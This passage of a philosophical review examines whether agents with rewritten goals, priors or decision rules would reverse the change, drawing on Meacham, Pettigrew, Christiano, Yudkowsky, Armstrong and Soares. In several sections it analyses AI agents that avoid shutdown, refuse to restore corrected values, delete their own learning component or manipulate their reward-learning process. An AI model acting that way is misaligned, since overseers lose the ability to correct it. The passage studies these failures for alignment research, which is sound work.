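Meacham's other version uses the agent's current utilities and averages over the initial probabilities it now thinks it might have had. By its own standards, the agent will then still favor keeping new goals, but it may not favor keeping a new prior. Suppose an agent's prior is now 0.8, but it thinks there is a 3/4 chance that it began with 0.2 and a 1/4 chance that it began with 0.8. It plans with the average, 0.35. Retaliating is then worth −7, which is better than −10, so the agent retaliates, as it would have before the change.

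The theory depends on what counts as an agent's initial probabilities. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first ones the agent ever had. He prefers "ur-priors", the probabilities the agent ought to have if it had no evidence, and also mentions using the initial probabilities of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. If the agent plans from the ur-priors it thinks it ought to have, changing its mind about them changes its plan. Macé and colleagues propose something similar, in which awareness growth is a reason for the change of mind.

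Meacham argues that cohesive theories recommend themselves in cases where standard ones do not. But his test covers only agents that expect to update properly on evidence, keep the same utilities and follow the rule they have adopted. It leaves out agents that expect awareness growth to change their ur-priors, so it does not show that they would choose to stay open-minded.

A more basic objection is that there may be no fact about which prior an agent should have had. To reconstruct it, Alice has to ignore what she has observed but use what she has thought of, and these are hard to separate when one event supplies both. The predictor's dare is evidence about the predictor, and it also made her think of crazy predictors. If she lets the evidence influence the reconstructed prior, she is partly updating after all. Macé and colleagues take a theory of how an agent should set its priors as an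 input and do not try to settle the question themselves.

### What philosophers say about awareness growth

The best-known rule for awareness growth is reverse Bayesianism, proposed by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. Roughly, when an agent thinks of a new possibility, it should keep the same ratio between the probabilities of any two incompatible possibilities it had already considered. This doesn't help in Chicken, because Alice had considered only normal predictors and so has no ratio to preserve. The rule allows her to give crazy predictors a probability of 0.05 or 0.5, and she would dare at one of these values and swerve at the other.

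The rule may also be wrong. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, imagines someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics and assigns probability 1/3 each to her being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. They then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. They might reasonably assign 1/4 to each of the four positions, since they would have done so had they known of all four from the start. The probability that Jan is a liberal is now twice the probability that she is a conservative, although the two used to be equal.

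Alice does just what Macé and colleagues recommend, but her value for p depends heavily on how she lists the possibilities. If she divided crazy predictors into reckless and vengeful ones and gave each of the resulting three types the same probability, p would rise from 1/2 to 2/3 without her learning anything about predictors.

Pettigrew then examines what six arguments for the usual rule for updating on evidence imply about awareness growth. They support three different norms for it, ranging from one that permits any response to one that he thinks is implausibly strict. He concludes that rationality constrains responses to awareness growth much less than it does responses to evidence. If he is right, two open-minded agents with the same history could reconstruct different priors, act on opposite policies, and both be rational.

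Other philosophers disagree about how far the old probabilities should guide the new ones. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) ask whether agents should hold fixed whatever the new possibility does not directly affect. Macé and colleagues cite them as arguing that reverse Bayesianism fails as a general norm, because becoming aware of something can be evidence about the possibilities the agent already had in mind. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends orthodox Bayesianism and holds that awareness growth is gaining the ability to draw finer distinctions. If Alice had set aside 0.05 for predictors unlike any she had thought of, and only divided up that 0.05 when crazy ones occurred to her, p could not exceed 0.05 and she would go on daring.

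Schipper (2025) lets an agent replace its prior altogether. The agent has several candidate priors and a degree of confidence in each, and uses the one it trusts most. When it becomes aware of something new, it revises all the candidates and its confidence in them, and may then use a different one. Such an agent might return to its old prior after a rewrite, but only if the rewrite left that prior among the candidates.

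A prior can also seem wrong when the agent has discovered no new possibility. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, describes someone choosing between two theories that fit the evidence equally well, one simpler and the other more unified. They may come to care more about unification than they used to, and it seems reasonable for them to change their probabilities accordingly. He considers treating ur-priors as evidential standards that can change in this way. He does not say how they should change, and he suggests that perhaps no norms govern this. Without such norms, an agent could move its probability for a theory from 0.2 to 0.8 and back again without either change being a mistake.

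### Deferring to people

Christiano made his suggestion in a comment on the 2016 page in which Yudkowsky argued that bad priors and decision theories do not correct themselves. Christiano agreed, but said designers could either work out the right settings in advance or build a system that wants to defer to people's judgments, including the judgments people would reach under ideal conditions. Such a system would use its first prior and decision theory provisionally, and replace them with whatever people would endorse on reflection. Christiano thought the second approach much more promising, because the system would already need to be able to defer to people about values.

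This proposal leaves goals, prior and choice rule all open to revision, apart from the goal of deferring. Suppose the system's number has moved from 0.2 to 0.8, and it finds out that people would settle on 0.2 after careful thought. It then has grounds on the merits for going back, since by its own standards the right prior is the one people would endorse. It also has a reason to preserve its desire to defer, because without that desire it would be less likely to do what people would endorse. (If they would tell it on reflection to stop deferring, it should stop.)

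Deferring to people does not guarantee that the system can deter anyone. If people would predictably conclude after an attack that it should hold back, potential attackers would know in advance that it would not retaliate.

Yudkowsky objected that having the system predict what people would say sweeps the unsolved problems "under the rug", into whatever part of the system models the people. He imagined a designer who has never heard of Pascal's mugging, in which someone promises a reward so large that it dominates the expected utility, even though it is very unlikely to arrive. The designer builds an AI with a very broad prior and a utility function that adds up benefits. It behaves sensibly in training, then gives in to a mugging once it is powerful. Yudkowsky thought a system that predicted people's choices could fail similarly. The simplest explanation of the choices it had seen might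 be that people add up benefits, and this could be wrong in the same unusual cases.

Christiano was not persuaded that a provisional prior or decision theory would lead to disaster, particularly in systems that choose individual acts by how people would judge them, and he knew of no convincing examples. Pascal's mugging and blackmail did not seem to arise for such systems, and he thought that safeguards the systems needed anyway would rule out some of the stranger failures. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano was imagining a superintelligence that had access to brain scans and could predict people well, and was assuming that someone would notice a wrong prediction before it did fatal harm. Christiano replied that he felt just as confident about existing machine learning systems.

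Their disagreement is partly about how well a system can predict people. But the prior it uses to predict them also limits which changes it can reverse. If a rewrite moved its number to 0.8 and also convinced it that people would endorse 0.8, it would keep the new number out of deference to them. Evidence about people could still correct it if it updated on that evidence.

An updateless system might not. A discussion in the comments on *In defense of open-minded UDT* concerns an AI that is unsure whether people ultimately value puppies or rainbows. It gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 and will find out before it acts. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The result depends on whether their values concern only the world they live in or extend equally to the world the AI might have found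 itself in:

| Policy | Values cover one world | Values cover both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbows in both worlds | 50 | 100 |
| Puppies in both worlds | 45 | 90 |
| Whatever people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |

If people's values cover both worlds, the updateless AI makes rainbows even after learning that they want puppies, because it still gives weight to the case in which they wanted rainbows everywhere. An updating AI would drop that case and make puppies. So an AI designed to learn people's values may still fail to act on what it learns, because its choice rule gives weight to possibilities it has already ruled out.

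Demski makes a similar argument about priors. Suppose designers want an AI to use the human prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates. They cannot tell which is correct, but the AI will be able to. If planning from an even mixture of the two would be catastrophic as judged by the correct one, the designers should want the AI to update on which is correct, even if it is updateless about everything else. Demski says people are in the same position because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

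A commenter replied that there is no general way to tell safe updates from unsafe ones, because an opponent could punish an agent for any update, including an update on which beliefs it endorses. Demski was willing to assume that no opponent punishes this kind of update to get clean results, as long as the resulting theory also copes reasonably well when one does. Without that assumption, an updateless agent that expects such opponents to be common enough has a reason to stop updating on which beliefs it endorses, and so to give up this way of correcting its prior.

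## Partial and combined changes, on which the views disagree

The views described so far fit an agent that changes one part completely and leaves the rest alone. But an agent might instead change two parts one after the other, change only its estimate of what it ought to want, or adopt a new part while still believing in the old one. In these cases it is harder to say which standard the agent should apply to an undo option, or whether evidence will reverse the change without an undo option.

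### The order of the changes

Suppose someone raises an updating agent's probability that the attacker is undeterrable from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent will receive one intelligence report and will become fully updateless at some point. The report is favourable with probability 0.9 if the attacker is responsive and 0.1 if it is undeterrable. A favourable report lowers the agent's probability from 0.8 to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. Retaliating is the better policy when this probability is below 0.5.

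If the agent becomes updateless after a favourable report, it plans from a probability of 0.31. Retaliating is then worth −6.2 and holding back −10, so it becomes a retaliator, as it would have with its original prior. The evidence has corrected the agent, and becoming updateless makes that correction as hard to undo as the error would have been.

If the agent becomes updateless before the report, it keeps planning from 0.8, and its action depends on what the attackers know. In one version, responsive attackers see the report before they make their forecasts. In the other, they study the policy the agent adopts when it becomes updateless but never see the report. They then stay away only if the policy is to retaliate whatever the report says.

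| Policy adopted before the report, valued at 0.8 | Attackers see the report | Attackers do not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Always retaliate | −16 | −16 |
| Retaliate only after a favourable report | −9 | −12.6 |
| Always hold back | −10 | −10 |

When attackers see the report, the agent retaliates after a favourable one, so the order of the changes makes no difference. When attackers don't see the report, the agent does not retaliate, even after a favourable report has persuaded it that the attacker is probably responsive. It would also refuse to restore its old prior at that point, because it would then retaliate, and a policy of retaliating only after favourable reports is worth −12.6.

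The agent might foresee this and wait for the report before becoming updateless. If attackers study whatever policy it then adopts, waiting is worth −9 to an agent whose probability is 0.8, and switching at once is worth −10. For an agent at 0.2, the figures are −3 and −4. Either agent would give up as much as 1 to wait. An agent at 0.99 would not, because a favourable report would lower its probability only to 0.92 and it would hold back anyway. Waiting also has a disadvantage if attackers make their forecasts before the report arrives.

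A similar choice arises for an agent that learns by calculating. Garrabrant (2017), in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, points out that the usual models of updateless agents assume the agents know all of logic from the start, so the first self can choose a policy that later selves follow without thinking. A realistic agent gets smarter, and its early self cannot write out a response to everything it might later prove. The early self has to choose a program to run instead, which hands control to a more powerful successor that it does not understand. Thinking longer first would help it avoid bad early guesses, but it might then work out what its rivals have committed to and lose the advantage of ignoring them.

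### Agents that learn their goals

An agent that is unsure of its goals can treat them partly as a matter of fact. Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, proposed agents of this kind, which assign probabilities to different utility functions and revise them on evidence. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes the value of an act a as

V(a) = Σ P(w | e, a) · [Σ u(w) · P(C(u) | w)]

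The outer sum runs over possible worlds w, and the inner sum runs over utility functions u. The agent's evidence so far is e, and P(C(u) | w) is the probability that u is the correct function if w is the actual world. "Correct" means only that the designers programmed the agent to treat certain facts as relevant to its values.

In the deterrence case, suppose the agent is unsure whether its designers want it to have the original goals or the exchanged goals, which swap the values of retaliating and holding back. A rewrite has raised its probability for the exchanged goals from 0.1 to 0.8. After an attack, retaliating is worth 0.8 × −10 + 0.2 × −20 = −12, and holding back is worth −18. Then a message arrives that is nine times as likely if the original goals are correct. The probability of the exchanged goals falls to 0.31, so retaliating is worth −16.9, holding back is worth −13.1, and the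 agent holds back.

So evidence can correct this agent's estimate of its goals, just as it can correct an updating agent's estimate of the attacker. The agent also has a reason to seek that evidence. If it could get a conclusive answer from its designers before responding, it would expect to lose 10 whatever they said, so asking is worth 2 to it. Until it hears from them, however, it would refuse to restore the old estimate of 0.1, because that would lead it to hold back.

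An offer to undo the change may itself be evidence that the change was a mistake. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that is unsure which of three utility functions is correct and has begun to favour one of them. It sees its programmers approach the shutdown button and concludes that the function it favoured is wrong. If it thinks they know which of the other two is right, it may prefer to be shut down and leave matters to them. But by its own estimate, it would do better to avoid the shutdown, learn what they know and act on it. The agent in the deterrence case can likewise learn from an offer to restore its old estimate without accepting the offer.

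### Why a learner might stop learning

Armstrong's main example is an absurd agent that thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. If it asks, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, with an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it should ask.

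A small change in the formula reverses this. If the agent replaces P(C(u) | w) with the probability of u given its present evidence and act, it uses its present, divided values to score what it will do after hearing the answer. Asking is then worth only 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 1, so the agent decides not to ask. Armstrong finds that Dewey's paper mixes the two formulas.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes the same danger in a system that can modify itself. The system currently gives high ratings to outcomes full of cheap mechanical figures that imitate happy people. It predicts that further training would lower those ratings and lead it to build fewer figures. If it chooses the act with the best results by its present ratings, it may delete the part of itself that learns. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will stop itself from learning if learning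 works by replacing its utility function, since each lesson then changes its goals.

Using the right formula isn't enough if the agent can influence what it learns. Suppose the agent in Armstrong's example already knows that the answer will be "cake", but its estimate stays at 50–50 until it hears the answer. Asking is worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it avoids asking. Armstrong proposes a condition called conservation of expected ethics, which requires that no act change the probability the agent expects to end up assigning to any utility function, even given any further fact. So an agent that meets the condition and knows it would hear "cake" must already believe that cake is right.

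Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, state a stronger requirement. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the probability of each reward function R after a history h has the form

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the environments μ that the agent might be in. The environment settles which reward function is correct, or how likely each is to be, and the agent's acts can only help it find out. An instruction to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago meets this requirement. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour's time, the agent can write the note itself. Armstrong and colleagues suggest referring to what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still write a note, but doing so would tell it nothing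 about the reward.

One test of the difference uses a simulated robot that can collect money, worth 10 if it should be a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if it should be a doctor. Each step costs 0.1, and the robot can learn which career is correct by visiting either parent. In one version, the robot knows that both parents would say "doctor", but its estimate stays at 50–50 until it asks. It therefore collects the money without asking, expecting 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function, it gets −0.1.

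Suppose the robot started out certain that it should be a doctor, and a rewrite left it at 50–50. It would refuse to have its certainty restored, because that would lead it to the stethoscope, which is worth at most 0.9. It would refuse even though it knew exactly what its parents would say. The altered probability is therefore as entrenched as a goal. A robot with an uninfluenceable process would already have used what it knew about its parents and gone for the stethoscope.

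Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent will almost certainly be able to manipulate it. Designers who want to correct the process later therefore also have to worry that the agent will influence their corrections.

Even a well-designed learner protects its rule for learning. According to Arbital, an AI will resist changes to the rule that connects evidence with goals, just as it would resist changes to fixed goals. Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve also behaves like a fixed goal. If the agent in the deterrence case thought nothing could ever show which goals were correct, its estimate of 0.8 would give it a permanent mixture of the two. It would value retaliating at −12 and holding back at −18, and it would refuse to undo the change however much it later observed.

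### A new goal under an old preference about what to want

People sometimes have wants they would rather not have. Suppose an agent has swapped the values it assigns to retaliating and holding back, but still has its old higher-order preference for being an agent that hates all harm. After an attack, it values retaliating at −10 and holding back at −20. If it undoes the change, it will hold back, but it will also have the goals it prefers to have.

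The higher-order preference may simply be another desire with a weight. If having the old goals is worth 15 to the agent, undoing the change is worth −20 + 15 = −5 and it should accept. If having them is worth less than 10, it should refuse. An agent that accepts would be doing so on the merits, because the benefit comes from having the old goals again and not from a bribe.

Alternatively, the higher-order preference might have authority over the agent's other goals, as facts about its designers' wishes do for a value learner. The agent would then treat its wish to retaliate as a mistake about what to want, and would undo the change however strong that wish was. The two cases differ when the stakes are higher. If holding back were worse than retaliating by 30 instead of 10, the agent that gives its old goals a weight of 15 would refuse the undo option, while the agent whose higher-order preference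 has authority would still accept it.

In both cases the agent ranks the two options, so there is a fact about which it prefers. A third agent might have no settled way to combine its preferences. Its goals favour keeping the change, its higher-order preference favours undoing it, and the agent ranks neither option above the other. It has no grounds for undoing the change, since undoing it does not rank strictly higher, but it has no grounds for keeping it either. There is no further fact about what it "really" prefers. It might later acquire a ranking, but that would be another change to the agent.

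### A new rule in an agent that believes the old theory

An agent might start choosing by an updateless rule while still believing that CDT is the correct theory of rationality. After an attack, its rule requires it to refuse the undo option, although CDT recommends accepting.

What the agent does depends on which choices the new rule governs. If the rule governs only its response to attackers, and CDT still governs decisions about its own design, the agent will undo the change, much like an agent that has acquired only a disposition. If the updateless rule governs every choice, the agent will refuse while believing that refusing is irrational. Parfit's distinction between a useful disposition and a rational act allows for this.

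Whether this second agent has grounds for reversal depends on what counts as its choice rule. If the rule is the procedure that turns its goals and probabilities into choices, the agent has no such grounds. If its standards are instead its considered beliefs about rationality, it has excellent grounds but cannot act on them. Both descriptions fit everything the agent believes and does, so learning more about its behaviour would not decide between them.

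The belief could still affect the choice through the agent's goals. Suppose the agent also wants to act as the correct theory requires, and undoing the change after an attack would satisfy that want. At p = 0.2, satisfying it would have to be worth more than 6 to the agent to alter the choice, just as a payment for undoing the change would have to be.

Garrabrant argues that an agent is reflectively stable only if what its future self wants never conflicts with what its past self wants. This requires a single centre of control that lasts through time and is simple enough for even the early agent to follow. An agent that believes CDT but chooses by an updateless rule has two candidates for that role. If the part that believes CDT can edit the rest, the updateless rule may not last. If the updateless rule controls the editing, it may remove the belief, provided the belief ever interferes with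 it. This predicts which part will survive, but it does not show that that part was right.

Garrabrant also discusses "son of X", the agent that an agent X would turn itself into. Son-of-CDT is one example. When a limited agent gains computing power and can rewrite itself, the later agent is both the son of the early one and its updateless version, because it follows the program the early agent chose before knowing the results of its later calculations. But Garrabrant finds such agents unsatisfying to think about. To predict one, we must first work out what X would choose, and anyone with an independent reason to like the resulting agent would probably describe it without mentioning X.

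One reply is that anyone who trusts X's decisions should also trust its decision to replace itself, and anyone who does not trust them is in trouble anyway. This is persuasive about whether to build X, but less helpful about reversal. CDT gives one piece of advice about being a retaliator before an attack and the opposite advice afterward, so trusting CDT does not settle which advice to follow. Choosing a successor is also riskier than most decisions. An updating agent with a prior of 0.99 can recover from many bad choices as evidence comes in, but it may lose the means to do so if it makes itself updateless too early.

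### Whose standard decides, and what evidence can reach

Much of the disagreement about these cases is over which standard should determine whether to undo a change. MacIntosh, like Everitt and colleagues, uses the agent's present goals. Versions of Gauthier's and Meacham's views use an earlier standard, and Christiano uses people's considered judgment.

To settle this against the agent's present standards, someone would have to show that the changed agent has a reason to defer to an earlier or outside standard even if its present goals, beliefs and choice rule don't support doing so. MacIntosh's contrast between beliefs and goals suggests that such an argument is more likely to succeed for beliefs than for goals.

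A formal model could settle the narrower question of which partly changed agents would leave themselves as they are. It would have to represent the agent's goals, prior and choice rule separately, specify which of them controls rewriting, and include restoring each part as a possible act. Everitt and colleagues come close to including an explicit undo option, since their agent can go back to its old policy or utility function at any step. (In the policy version, the old policy must have a name, because there are more policies than names.) But their model does not cover a rewritten prior or attempts by other people to change the agent back. It also gives the agent only one utility function at a time, so it cannot represent an agent whose goals conflict with its preferences about what to want.

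The other disagreement is whether evidence can correct the altered part. For goals, Armstrong and colleagues' definition gives a test. If the agent treats some fact about its environment as determining which goals are correct, and can't influence that fact, evidence can correct a rewritten estimate of those goals. If it treats no fact as determining this, as with the agent that wants retaliation for its own sake, no observation will count against its new goals.

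For priors, there is still no theorem on when an agent that becomes updateless with a strange prior will eventually act as it would have with its original one. The intelligence report example suggests that such a theorem would need a condition on what opponents know, because the same report corrected the agent's behaviour when attackers could see it but not when they could not.

For choice rules, someone would have to describe an observation that an updateless agent and a son-of-CDT agent would both accept as showing that one of their rules was mistaken. The record of how well each kind of agent does would not be enough, since both agents can accept that record without agreeing that either rule was mistaken.
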